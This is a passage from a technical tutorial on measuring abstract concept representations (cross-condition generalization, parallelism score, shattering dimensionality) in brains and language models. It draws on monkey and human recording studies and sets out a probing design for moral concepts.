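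PS cannot detect an interaction that changes only the distance between good and bad deeds. Suppose bad grammar halves that distance without changing the direction from one to the other, so that c is parallel to a. The four centres then form what Bernardi and colleagues call a trapezoid. PS is still 1, but a probe trained on grammatical sentences gets only 84 percent of the ungrammatical ones right. No probe could do better on those sentences, because their moral signal is weaker. Measuring the length of the difference in each condition, as well as its direction, would reveal the interaction.

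### Testing both concepts

A high CCGP for moral value doesn't establish that moral value and grammar are factorized, because it is also as high as it can be in the clustered arrangement, where the model doesn't represent grammar at all. For the two to be factorized, a grammar probe trained on good deeds must also work on bad ones, and vice versa.

The two results can differ a lot when one signal is stronger. In the lopsided example from the discussion of Cho and colleagues' results, a has length 3, b has length 1 and their cosine is 0.3. CCGP for moral value is practically 1, because grammar moves the moral threshold very little compared with the distance between good and bad deeds. CCGP for grammar is 0.53, because a sentence's moral value moves it almost as far along the grammatical direction as its grammar does. Testing only the moral probe would make the concepts look factorized, while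 testing only the grammar probe would make them look thoroughly entangled.

### Context in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues developed these measures to study how two monkeys represented a rule that was not shown on the screen. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and looked at one of four fractal images. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct response reversed for every image, and the reward changed for two of them.

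The two sets of rules are the two contexts. After the monkeys had experienced the change with one or more images, they responded correctly more often than chance to images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they seem to have inferred that the whole set of rules had changed instead of relearning each image separately.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons, of which 629 were in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex.

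Just before each image appeared, ordinary decoders could read most of the 35 dichotomies in all three areas, but few dichotomies had above-chance cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). Context and the previous trial's reward had above-chance CCGP in every area. The previous action had above-chance CCGP only in the two frontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could also read it in the hippocampus.

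The two measures differed most clearly after the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder could then identify the context with about 90 percent accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, decoding accuracy was also about 90 percent, but CCGP was about 0.8. Measuring decoding accuracy alone would not have shown that the neurons coded context differently in the two cases.

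A shifted threshold could have lowered CCGP in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as it does in the overlapping case, but this is less likely because Bernardi and colleagues report that CCGP and PS largely agreed. A monkey needs both the context and the identity of the image to choose the correct response, so they suggest that the neurons were combining the two, which may have made the code for context depend on the image. They did not record enough neurons to check what happened at the moment of decision.

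### Mistakes and the format of context

If the abstract format helps the monkeys, it should be weaker when they make mistakes. The researchers trained decoders on correct trials and compared their accuracy on correct and incorrect ones, using activity from before the image appeared. The table shows how much lower the scores were on incorrect trials, with standard deviations:

| Brain area | Drop in CCGP for context | Drop in ordinary decoding of context |
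|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The drop in CCGP was statistically significant in all three areas, while the drop in decoding accuracy was not significant in any of them. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that performance is related to the geometry of the code and not to whether context is decodable. The relation to geometry is well supported, but the claim that decodability is unrelated to performance is not. In the two frontal areas, decoding accuracy fell by nearly as much as CCGP, and its drop was not significant because the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP. The monkeys may have had a weaker representation of context on the trials they got wrong.

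### Human hippocampal neurons

*Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 2024) describes a similar experiment that Courellis, Minxha and colleagues ran with people. Seventeen volunteers with epilepsy already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded more than 3,000 neurons while the volunteers learned by trial and error whether to press a left or right button for each picture, such as a car or a piece of fruit. The correct button later switched for every picture, so a volunteer who noticed the first change could infer the rest.

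When volunteers made this inference successfully, the arrangement of activity in the hippocampus became orderly, with parallel planes for the two contexts. When they did not, it was disordered. The same structure appeared in volunteers who had learned the rules from verbal instructions. It did not appear in the amygdala or the recorded frontal areas. In the monkeys, however, context was also abstract in two frontal areas. Training may explain part of this difference, since the monkeys were already proficient before the recordings began.

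Like the monkeys' mistakes, the human results are correlational. An abstract code might make inference possible, or people might develop such a code because they have understood the task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) gave a text version of the task to language models, in which a researcher can also intervene on the code.

### Equal performance with different codes

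Two subjects can perform a task equally well using different abstract variables. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, studied two monkeys that had to look at one of two targets. A cue told them to stay with the target from the previous trial or shift to the other. Each instruction had two cues, a rectangle and a square.

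Both monkeys were equally accurate. But in the first monkey's prefrontal cortex, the shape of the cue had the highest CCGP while the cue was on the screen. A decoder could also read the rule, but the rule's CCGP was at chance. In the second monkey, the rule had the highest CCGP and shape was not represented abstractly. This led the researchers to reexamine the behaviour, and they found a matching difference in the monkeys' reaction times. Pooling the two monkeys' neurons could have hidden the neural difference.

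In the first monkey, the representation of the rule also changed over time, becoming abstract after the cue had disappeared. A language model might similarly represent a concept abstractly at one layer and in a context-dependent way at another, so it is safer to calculate CCGP separately for each model, layer and token position.

### What an interaction can be good for

Neural representations, even of value, often fall between the factorized and unabstract cases. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analyzed 929 neurons from five reward-related brain regions of six macaques. The monkeys chose between two gambles, one shown on each side of a screen. For each side, the researchers estimated the direction in neural activity that coded the gamble's value.

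In all five regions, the left and right directions were less correlated than they would have been if they differed only because of noise. The correlation was still above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex. Decoders trained on the value of left-hand gambles therefore worked on right-hand ones, though not perfectly.

Johnston and colleagues explain this with a model much like the four-case one. It starts from a rectangle, with value along one side and position along the other, and moves each corner in a random direction. They measured the sizes of the rectangle and the random shifts in the recordings, and used them to predict how often a decoder trained on one side of the screen would fail on the other. The predicted and measured error rates were nearly identical, which is good evidence that such a model captures what matters for CCGP.

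They also propose that the interaction ties each value to its position. If a brain represents two gambles at once in a perfectly factorized code, it can recover both values and both positions, but not which value belongs to which position. Stronger interactions make these mix-ups rarer but generalization worse. At intermediate strengths, both mix-ups and generalization errors are rare.

A sentence about a generous nurse and a cruel doctor seems to pose the same problem for a language model, which has to keep track of who was cruel. Some interaction between moral value and other concepts may therefore be useful, so a PS below 1 is not necessarily a defect. But models may not solve the problem this way, since they can also store information about the two people at different tokens.

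### How the test can mislead

A two-by-two design provides very little evidence against the random-centre null. When noise is negligible and the activations have many dimensions, four random centres put both omitted conditions on the correct side of the boundary about one time in five for a single split, and about one time in ten for both splits at once, so even a perfect CCGP is not significant at the 0.05 level. More noise makes perfect scores rarer under the null, but adding conditions is safer, for example several kinds of grammatical error or a third concept such as emotional tone.

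Noise affects PS much more than CCGP. In the factorized case with 2,048 dimensions, if each condition's centre is estimated from 100 sentences, the errors in the estimated moral directions are longer than the directions themselves. The measured PS is then about 0.28, although the true value is 1. With 1,000 sentences per condition, the measured PS is about 0.80. A probe based on the same 100 sentences per condition would still have a CCGP of about 0.85, because the errors point in directions that have little effect on how it classifies new sentences.

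A low PS therefore has to be compared with a noise ceiling, like the one Johnston and colleagues used. One way to get this ceiling is to estimate the moral direction twice within the same grammatical condition, from two separate sets of sentences, each as large as the sets used for PS. If the cosine between these two estimates is also 0.28, the low PS is not evidence of an interaction.

CCGP can't detect a confound that all the conditions share. If the bad deeds are more unpleasant than the good ones whatever the grammar, a probe that detects only unpleasantness will pass the test. To rule this out, the researcher has to vary pleasantness too, as Cho and colleagues did, and test the probe at levels of pleasantness it wasn't trained on.

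The monkey experiment raises a similar question. In a commentary on the preprint by Bernardi and colleagues, Cody Walters asks how they can tell context from time, since trials in the same context occur in the same block. A decoder trained on some images and tested on others could succeed by detecting when the trials took place. The context switched back and forth many times, so a slow drift over the session is an unlikely explanation. But testing on held-out images can't rule out timing within blocks, because those images come from the same blocks as the training images.

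Researchers can also introduce a confound when they define the conditions. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* studies simulated networks that receive higher inputs in some contexts than in others. It splits the inputs into high and low at the mean of each context, so that every context contributes both kinds. With a single cutoff, most of the high inputs would have come from the same contexts. Sentence length or emotional intensity may need to be split the same way if it differs between good and bad deeds.

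A high CCGP shows generalization only across the conditions tested. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions they held out from the decoder were familiar to the monkeys, and they assume that the result carries over to new situations that are not too different. This assumption is risky for language models. Zolfaghari's probes, for example, mostly carried over to a second benchmark but not to paraphrases. A moral probe that works across grammatical forms may likewise fail across languages, narrators or document types, so each needs its own test.

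## Measuring how many other distinctions can be read out

CCGP and the parallelism score (PS) each measure how a network codes one chosen concept. Shattering dimensionality (SD) measures how well linear probes can read every way of splitting the same conditions into two equal groups, including splits with no name or obvious use. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the average accuracy over all these splits, called balanced dichotomies. Unlike CCGP, SD uses ordinary held-out accuracy. A perfectly factorized code limits how well probes can read most of these splits, so an SD above that limit is evidence that the concepts interact.

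### The exclusive-or

Four conditions have 3 balanced dichotomies, eight have 35 and sixteen have 6,435. With sixteen, testing a random sample is enough. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 across dichotomies, a sample of 200 estimates the average to within about 0.014.

For moral value and grammar, two of the three dichotomies are the concepts themselves. The third is the exclusive-or (XOR), which groups good grammatical sentences with bad ungrammatical ones and separates them from the other two conditions. Its label is the product mg, so in the four-case model only the interaction c encodes it.

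When c is zero, no linear probe can separate the two XOR groups. A probe gives each corner of the square a score, and the two pairs of opposite corners always have equal total scores. To separate the groups, the probe would have to score both corners of one pair above its threshold and both corners of the other below it, which would make the totals unequal. The same argument holds for the rhombus.

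The table gives the results for the four cases. Each probe for SD points along the difference between the two groups' average activations, with its threshold halfway between those averages.

| Case | Moral value | Grammar | XOR | SD | CCGP for moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Overlapping | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Distorted | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
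| Unabstract | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

SD rises and CCGP falls from the factorized case to the unabstract one. The overlapping case has the lowest SD because the overlap makes each concept harder to read out without making the XOR easier.

The trade-off is only partial. The distance between the two XOR groups grows in proportion to the length of c, while the drop in CCGP grows with the square of that length when c is short. Lengthening c from 0 to 0.3 raises XOR accuracy from 0.50 to 0.73 but lowers CCGP only from 0.98 to 0.96. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2 raises both XOR accuracy and CCGP above 0.99 in the distorted case. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of distortions combine high shattering dimensionality with high CCGP.

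An XOR accuracy somewhat above 0.5 doesn't prove there is an interaction. A boundary that cuts off one corner of the square gets three of the four conditions right, for an accuracy of 0.75 without noise and about 0.70 with the noise assumed in the table. Most ways of training a probe don't find this boundary when the data are balanced, but some may.

### Mixed selectivity

SD comes from research on single neurons. A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to one variable, and linear mixed selectivity if its response is the sum of separate responses to several variables. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to one variable depends on the value of another. Only neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity contribute to c.

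Bernardi and colleagues based SD on an earlier measure of dimensionality, which neuroscientists had applied to the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. The earlier measure counts how many of all possible two-way groupings of the task's conditions, balanced or not, a linear decoder can make. The count was close to its maximum for the task's 24 conditions. When the monkeys made mistakes recalling two objects, the count fell, although decoders could still identify both objects. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses, which suggests that the monkeys needed combinations of facts about the task, not just the separate facts.

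Later evidence complicates this account. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it compares. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make information more robust to noise, whether or not any task requires the combinations. A brain or network may therefore contain interactions between variables without using the combinations for any task.

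### Comparing SD with a factorized model

In the monkeys that had to track a hidden context, SD before the image appeared was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate cortex. After the image appeared, it was 0.88 or 0.89 in all three.

For comparison, on a perfect cube, the factorized arrangement of eight conditions, a probe based on differences of means can read 7 of the 35 dichotomies without error. Its accuracy is 75 percent on another 24 and 50 percent on the remaining 4. This gives an SD of 0.77 without noise, higher than the monkeys' values before the image.

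Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a factorized model with a realistic amount of noise. They placed the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until the CCGP for context, reward and action matched the recordings. They then drew 10,000 simulated trials per condition, calculated the shattering dimensionality (SD), and repeated the procedure 100 times for each brain area. The SD of the recordings was higher than in every repetition, by more than ten times the standard deviation across repetitions. Although several variables were abstract, the neurons' code was therefore not perfectly factorized and was closer to the distorted case.

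The test is sound, but the gap in SD overstates the interaction. In the distorted case, CCGP is 0.91 partly because the moral direction rotates. A factorized model can match that figure only by weakening the moral signal, which also lowers its ordinary accuracy to 0.91. Its SD is then 0.77, compared with 0.93 for the distorted case. About 0.05 of this 0.16 gap comes from the weakened signals, and the rest comes from the XOR. Studies that use this comparison on a language model should therefore also report the accuracy for each dichotomy.

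### A network that reads digits

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. They analysed the second, treating each digit as a condition.

Probes could read all 35 dichotomies, and SD was 0.96, so SD alone could not have shown what the network had been trained to do. CCGP was above the range for random arrangements only for the two dichotomies that the network had learned to report.

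The network also kept far more information than it needed. The digits 1 and 3 have the same labels in its tasks, since both are odd and small, and so do the digits in three other pairs. If the second layer had represented only parity and size, the two digits in each pair would have shared a corner of a square, and SD would have been about 0.70.

### Judgments that depend on a combination

Suppose a rescuer or an attacker asks where a person is hiding, and the answer may be true or false. Most people would approve of a true answer to the rescuer and a false one to the attacker, and disapprove of the other two combinations. The verdict is the XOR of honesty and the questioner's intentions.

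In a factorized code, a linear probe can distinguish the protective lie from the other three answers because it occupies one corner of the square. But no linear probe can separate the protective lie and the honest answer to the rescuer from the two wrong answers, because that requires an interaction. SD, or more directly the accuracy of the XOR probe, shows whether the activations contain an interaction that a linear readout could use.

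Such an interaction can itself be a concept. If the model represents whether the answer was right, then c is the direction of that verdict. If the researcher had crossed the verdict with honesty instead, the questioner's intentions would have been the XOR, so what counts as an interaction depends on which concepts the researcher chose to cross. An interaction may also be part of what the probes for moral dilemmas detected, since most of their direction lay outside the plane of the two foundations in conflict.

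A model with a low SD may still be able to make such judgments. SD measures only what a linear readout can do at one layer, and later layers are nonlinear, so they can compute the verdict from a perfect square.

### Why SD is often near its ceiling in language models

Seven dimensions are enough for every grouping of eight conditions to be linearly separable, and a language model's activations have thousands. Even a tiny interaction can then be readable. If c has length 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, XOR accuracy is 0.99 and SD is 0.998, but PS is 0.995. By PS the concepts are almost perfectly factorized, while by SD they look completely mixed. (SD is also not a count of dimensions. Bernardi and colleagues found that it could be high when a few principal components described the neural activity well.)

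The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* examines probes for XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. Its author thought these XORs were clearly not useful for anything. One commenter suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads. A small but systematic difference of this kind is enough for a probe to read out the XOR.

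Another commenter tested a different model on product reviews prefixed with the name Alice or Bob. Probes for the name and for the sentiment were each more than 90 percent accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75 percent. A probe can reach 75 percent by separating just one of the four combinations of name and sentiment from the other three, so this preliminary result is weak evidence for an interaction.

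SD is more informative for value concepts if the probes are tested on new acts as well as new sentences. Otherwise, if each condition describes its own few acts, a probe can learn any grouping of the conditions by recognizing the acts. It also helps to repeat the measurement on a network with scrambled weights, as the post's author did with LLaMA-2-13B. If the XOR is just as readable there, the model did not learn the interaction.

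### What training should produce

Theory gives some idea of when to expect a factorized code. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) gave networks a scrambled, high-dimensional version of five underlying variables. They trained the networks on one or more yes-or-no tasks, each of which split the variables' space with a flat boundary. The activations collapsed onto a single line when there was one task, but with eight tasks, a probe trained on half of the space was more than 90 percent accurate on the other half.

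The kind of task also mattered. Networks did not develop a strongly abstract code when Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned its cells to two classes. A network that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries and more than 45 grid tasks still developed a strongly abstract code, with a smaller nonlinear part for the grid tasks. This is the distorted case again, and it suggests that a network adds interactions when its tasks depend on combinations.

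Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) prove a stronger result in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative. If such a network is trained to report each variable separately, with a small penalty on large weights, PS is exactly 1 at every optimum. The proof requires enough hidden units and inputs that are either uncorrelated or already partly organized by the variables. The result can fail if the inputs vary more in other ways. At the optimum, all examples with the same labels also map to one point. The digit network was evidently far from this state, since its SD was 0.96 rather than 0.70.

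Real networks stop short of the optimum, and their targets are seldom so clean. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out the whole course of training for a simplified linear network with two concepts. Let ν be the squared length of the interaction divided by the squared length of the concept's direction, so that PS = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). At the end of training, a network with one hidden layer has

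ν(hidden) = √(ν(inputs) × ν(targets))

PS is therefore 1 if either the inputs or the targets are free of interactions. Suppose instead that the inputs are unabstract (ν = 1) and that the interaction in the targets is a quarter as long as the concept's direction (ν = 1/16). The hidden layer then has a ν of 1/4 and a PS of 0.6, as in the distorted case. More layers bring the code closer to the targets. With six hidden layers, the last one has a PS of 0.83, and the limit as layers are added is 0.88. If the initial weights are very small, PS can also come close to 1 during training and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value.

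Yang and colleagues note that interactions may not be negligible in a language model's targets, which are the next words in a text. By this reasoning, moral value and grammar should be nearly factorized, because what follows a sentence rarely depends on their combination. Honesty and the questioner's intentions should interact much more, because whether praise or blame follows a lie depends on whom the lie protects. No one has derived these predictions for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so they are only a starting point.

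The nonlinear steps inside a network can add interactions. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common kinds of nonlinear unit never raise a positive PS and generally lower it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear step from the block just before the activations they measured. They used 18 concepts, each a difference between languages, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. PS rose for all 18, and probes generalized at least as well as before for 17 of them. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, so in this model the step accounts for little of the error that probes make in new conditions.

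## Running the measures together on a language model

Zeng and Wang applied ordinary decoding, CCGP and PS to language models, using a text version of the reversal task from the monkey and human experiments. They studied how the models represent the hidden context of a game. This context is not a value, but most of their procedure would also work for concepts such as wrongness, and its weak points show what a study of values should do differently.

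### A reversal task in text

In each session, the model reads a growing list of lines, each with a made-up word such as "baf", a response (left or right) and a reward. Four words appear in random order, and the correct response to each earns $5 or $25. Every 15 to 32 trials the context switches without warning, and the correct response to every word reverses. The researchers take the model's choice from the probabilities it gives to "left" and "right" after a new word. They then add the correct response and its reward to the text, whatever the model chose.

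As in the monkey experiment, a model that infers the change of context can reverse its other responses after seeing one new line, without relearning each word. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the first of these other responses after a switch was correct significantly more often than chance. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

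Context, response and reward size define eight conditions, which give 35 balanced dichotomies. For each condition, the researchers repeatedly drew 15 trials that the model had answered correctly. They took activations at the last token before the new word and the last token before the response. They left out the embedding layer and the final layer, joined the activations from the other layers into one vector, and repeated the analysis for the lower, middle and higher thirds of the model.

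With 35 dichotomies, one or two would pass a 0.05 threshold by luck. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one below 0.05 × rank/35. It accepts that result and every result ranked before it, which is meant to keep false positives to about 5 percent of the accepted results.

### Sessions with and without inference

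To test whether the code for context carries over between words, Zeng and Wang trained a probe for context on two of the words and tested it on the other two:

| Measure for context | Sessions with inference | Sessions without inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| CCGP | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| PS | 0.495 | 0.407 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Word identity had a decoding accuracy and a CCGP of about 0.99 in both kinds of session. The researchers conclude that inference is associated with a more disentangled code for context. However, context decoding already generalized fairly well in sessions without inference. In those sessions, CCGP was 88 percent as far above the chance level of 0.5 as ordinary decoding accuracy was, compared with 97 percent in sessions with inference. Most of the rise in CCGP therefore accompanied a general rise in how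 accurately context could be decoded.

Model size may explain part of the difference. Larger models showed inference more often (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of size), and context was also easier to decode in them. The significance test shuffled the labels "with inference" and "without inference" across all sessions, not within each model, so it could not separate the effect of inference from that of size. A comparison within the inference sessions is more convincing, because the geometry of context was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, especially as measured by PS.

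CCGP for context was higher before the new word than after it, at 0.911 in sessions with inference, but this result is less informative than it looks. The next word is random, so the model has no information yet about the response or the reward. The four conditions in each context therefore differ only by noise. This is the clustered arrangement, in which CCGP has to be about as high as ordinary decoding (0.921). PS rose from 0.60 without inference to 0.70 with it, but in this arrangement a stronger context signal would raise PS even if the direction were no more consistent.

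### Why the held-out conditions should match

In the analysis of all 35 dichotomies, CCGP for context after the new word was only 0.666 with inference and 0.576 without, although ordinary decoding with inference was about the same as before (0.861). The choice of held-out conditions probably accounts for much of the gap. Like Bernardi and colleagues, Zeng and Wang left out one condition from each side of the dichotomy and averaged over all 16 choices. In most of these choices, the two omitted conditions differ in response or reward as well as context. The remaining six conditions are then unbalanced, so a probe for context can pick up the other variables.

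This effect can be large even in a perfect cube. Suppose three variables have perpendicular directions of length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe is a difference of means. Accuracy on the omitted conditions is 98 percent if they differ only in the variable of interest and 73 percent if they differ in all three variables. The average over the 16 choices of omitted conditions is 87 percent. If the other two directions have length 2, the average falls to 39 percent, which is below guessing even though the code is perfectly factorized. Zeng and Wang used a different kind of linear probe, which should be less prone to this effect, but noise can bias it in the same way. In the lower layers, where word identity was easy to read and context was not, CCGP before any extra training was about 0.29, also below guessing.

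A study of value concepts can avoid the problem by holding out one level of one other variable at a time. For instance, to test whether wrongness generalizes to fiction, it would train on all the non-fictional conditions and test on all the fictional ones.

### Training the model and training the geometry

In one experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions of the task, with made-up words that did not appear in the evaluation. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 percent. Decoding of context rose from 0.750 to 0.869, CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 and PS from 0.481 to 0.638. The experiment compared the same models before and after training, so model size can't explain the result. But training also taught the models the task, so the geometry may have improved as a by-product.

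The other experiment trained the geometry directly. The researchers calculated the difference between the two contexts for each of the four combinations of response and reward, and penalized the model when these differences were not parallel. They did the same for response and for reward, and didn't train the model to predict any text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 percent. The accuracy of the first inferred response increased by 0.21 when they applied the penalty to the higher layers, by 0.17 for the middle layers, and by a non-significant 0.05 for the lower layers.

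This is better evidence that geometry matters for inference than a correlation would be, but it doesn't separate the effect of parallelism from other effects of the training. The penalty sorts activations by the true context and the correct response, so it gives the model information about the answers even without a prediction task. Running the same training with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain depends on that information. A penalty that moved the contexts further apart without making their differences parallel would be an even closer comparison.

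### Choosing tokens and layers

A text has to contain all the variables before the token where the researcher measures them. If a speaker's opinion comes after the description of an act, the activations at the end of the description are the same whatever the opinion is. A probe for wrongness would then generalize perfectly across opinions, but only because the training and test activations are identical. Measuring there is still a useful check, because a probe for the opinion should perform at chance.

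The choice of layer can bias the results, since the best of many layers tends to look better than it is. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on test data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. The gap was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which chose each layer on data separate from the test set and found that the peak over all layers was 0.001 to 0.019 higher.

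Choosing a layer separately for each condition can also hide a failure to generalize. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook language and tested them in other registers. AUROC fell by an average of 0.160 when the researchers chose the layer from textbook data alone, and by less when they used data from the other registers in choosing it.

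Choosing a layer using validation data from the training conditions can also lead to a poor choice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), validation selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, and the probes there were weak or near chance on most evaluations. If a probe performs best at a very early layer, it may be relying on individual words. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the best layer for detecting social bias was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type, and it was never the last layer. The paper attributes the early peaks to word-level cues.

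It therefore seems safest to fix a few depths in advance. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports how context moves concepts at 25, 50 and 75 percent of each model's depth. A study that needs a single best layer can choose it as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did, by cross-validation on the training data, with both members of each matched pair kept in the same fold.

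### A design with three crossed variables

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents wrongness in the same way whether or not the speaker approves of the act, and whether or not the act is fictional. The following design is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Each text has the form "At my office, Dana returned the wallet she had found. I approve of that." Three parts vary:

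| Variable | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | returned the wallet | kept the wallet |
| Speaker's view | I approve of that. | I object to that. |
| Setting | At my office | In the novel |

There are 480 pairs of acts like this one. Each act appears in every combination of view and setting, which gives 3,840 texts, or 480 per condition. Eighty pairs are for developing the probes and 400 are for the tests. Human raters check every variable, because readers might take "I approve of that" as praise for the novel's plot.

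The design needs many acts because a context doesn't move every concept the same way. Hu and colleagues compared about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. No single direction accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in how the words' activations moved. Placing an act in a novel may similarly move the activations for theft and betrayal in different ways.

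As with SD, CCGP will be too high unless the probes are tested on new acts, even when the condition is also new. PS has the same problem, because the difference between keeping and returning a wallet is partly about wallets. To avoid this, we can split the 400 pairs in half and compare the direction from one half in one condition with the direction from the other half in another condition. With 2,048 dimensions and the noise of the four-case model, the noise ceiling would be about 0.44 with 200 pairs in each half.

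In this design, the interaction (XOR) of wrongness and the speaker's view corresponds to whether the speaker judges the act correctly, which a model may well represent as a separate concept. The XOR of wrongness and setting has no such obvious meaning, so if a probe can read it, the model probably represents wrongness somewhat differently in fiction.

### The order of the analyses

For a model with 32 layers, we fix layers 8, 16 and 24 and the final period of each text before looking at any results. The analyses then run in this order:

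1. Train classifiers on the text alone, and probes on a copy of the model with random weights. If they generalize to new acts as well as the real probes do, rewrite the texts.
2. Decode each variable separately within every combination of the other two, and compare the accuracy with shuffled labels. If wrongness isn't readable even there, the later tests can't say how the model codes it.
3. Measure the overlap among the three directions, by cosine and by cross-decoding with new texts in which the trained variable is neutral.
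4. Test each variable across each of the other two, in both directions, and report accuracy and AUROC. The null is the random arrangement of condition centres. This gives six results per layer, each the average of two directions, or 18 in all, to which we apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
5. Calculate PS with a fixed pairing of conditions, and compare it with its noise ceiling as well as its null.
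6. Decode all 35 dichotomies to get SD, and compare it with a factorized model that matches the data. Report the four XORs separately (one for each pair of variables and one for all three), because a factorized code can't support them.
7. Intervene on each direction and measure the effects on the model's judgments of all three variables.

Measuring the size of the interactions also helps at step 6, because a probe can detect even a tiny one when there is little noise. An analysis of variance divides the variation among the eight condition centres into shares for each variable and each interaction. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does something similar for words and their parts of speech in three small language models. In the deepest layer, the interaction between word and part of speech had a share of 10 to 12 percent, while part of speech had only 5 to 7 percent. Sampling noise inflates the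 share of interactions, so this measure also needs its own null.

Any further choices should be based on the 80 development pairs. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how much selection can matter. In one representative model, they selected the neurons that best distinguished a concept. The separation was about six standard deviations on the data used for selection, but only about two on new data.

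### Reading combinations of results

PS and CCGP can disagree because PS ignores how far apart the classes are. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how accurate a probe is in a new condition after re-centring:

accuracy ≈ Φ(PS × d / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the two class centres in the new condition, σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is 68 percent when PS is 0.95 and d equals σ, but 93 percent when PS is 0.5 and d is six times σ.

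The formula also helps interpret the PS of 0.495 in Zeng and Wang's inference sessions. If we estimate d/2σ from ordinary decoding, a CCGP of 0.850 would require a PS of about 0.95. This rough calculation suggests that the measured PS is low mainly because each condition's centre came from only 15 trials.

The table assumes that the study held out matched conditions and new acts:

| Pattern | What it supports | Next test |
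|---|---|---|
| High decoding, CCGP at chance | The model has the information, but the probe depends on the condition. Either the direction rotates or the threshold shifts. | Check AUROC in the new condition. If it is also near 0.5, test the XOR. If it is high, measure overlap. |
| High PS, low CCGP | The direction is stable, but the threshold shifts or the signal is weak compared with the noise. | Re-centre the activations. If accuracy stays low, compare the distance between classes in each condition. |
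| High CCGP, overlapping directions | The probe works across conditions, but may still pick up the other concept. This is likely when the tested concept has the stronger signal. | Test the weaker concept's CCGP, then cross-decode on neutral texts. |
| High CCGP, high SD | The concept has an abstract format, and the code may also contain interactions. | Compare SD with the factorized model, and measure the XORs on new acts. |
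| CCGP well below 0.5 | The direction reverses in the new condition, or the threshold misplaces most of both classes. | Check the sign of the cosine between the two directions, and AUROC. |
| High CCGP for all variables, little overlap, SD no higher than in the factorized model | The concepts are factorized in the sense of neither overlapping nor interacting. | Intervene, since the concepts may still be causally coupled. |

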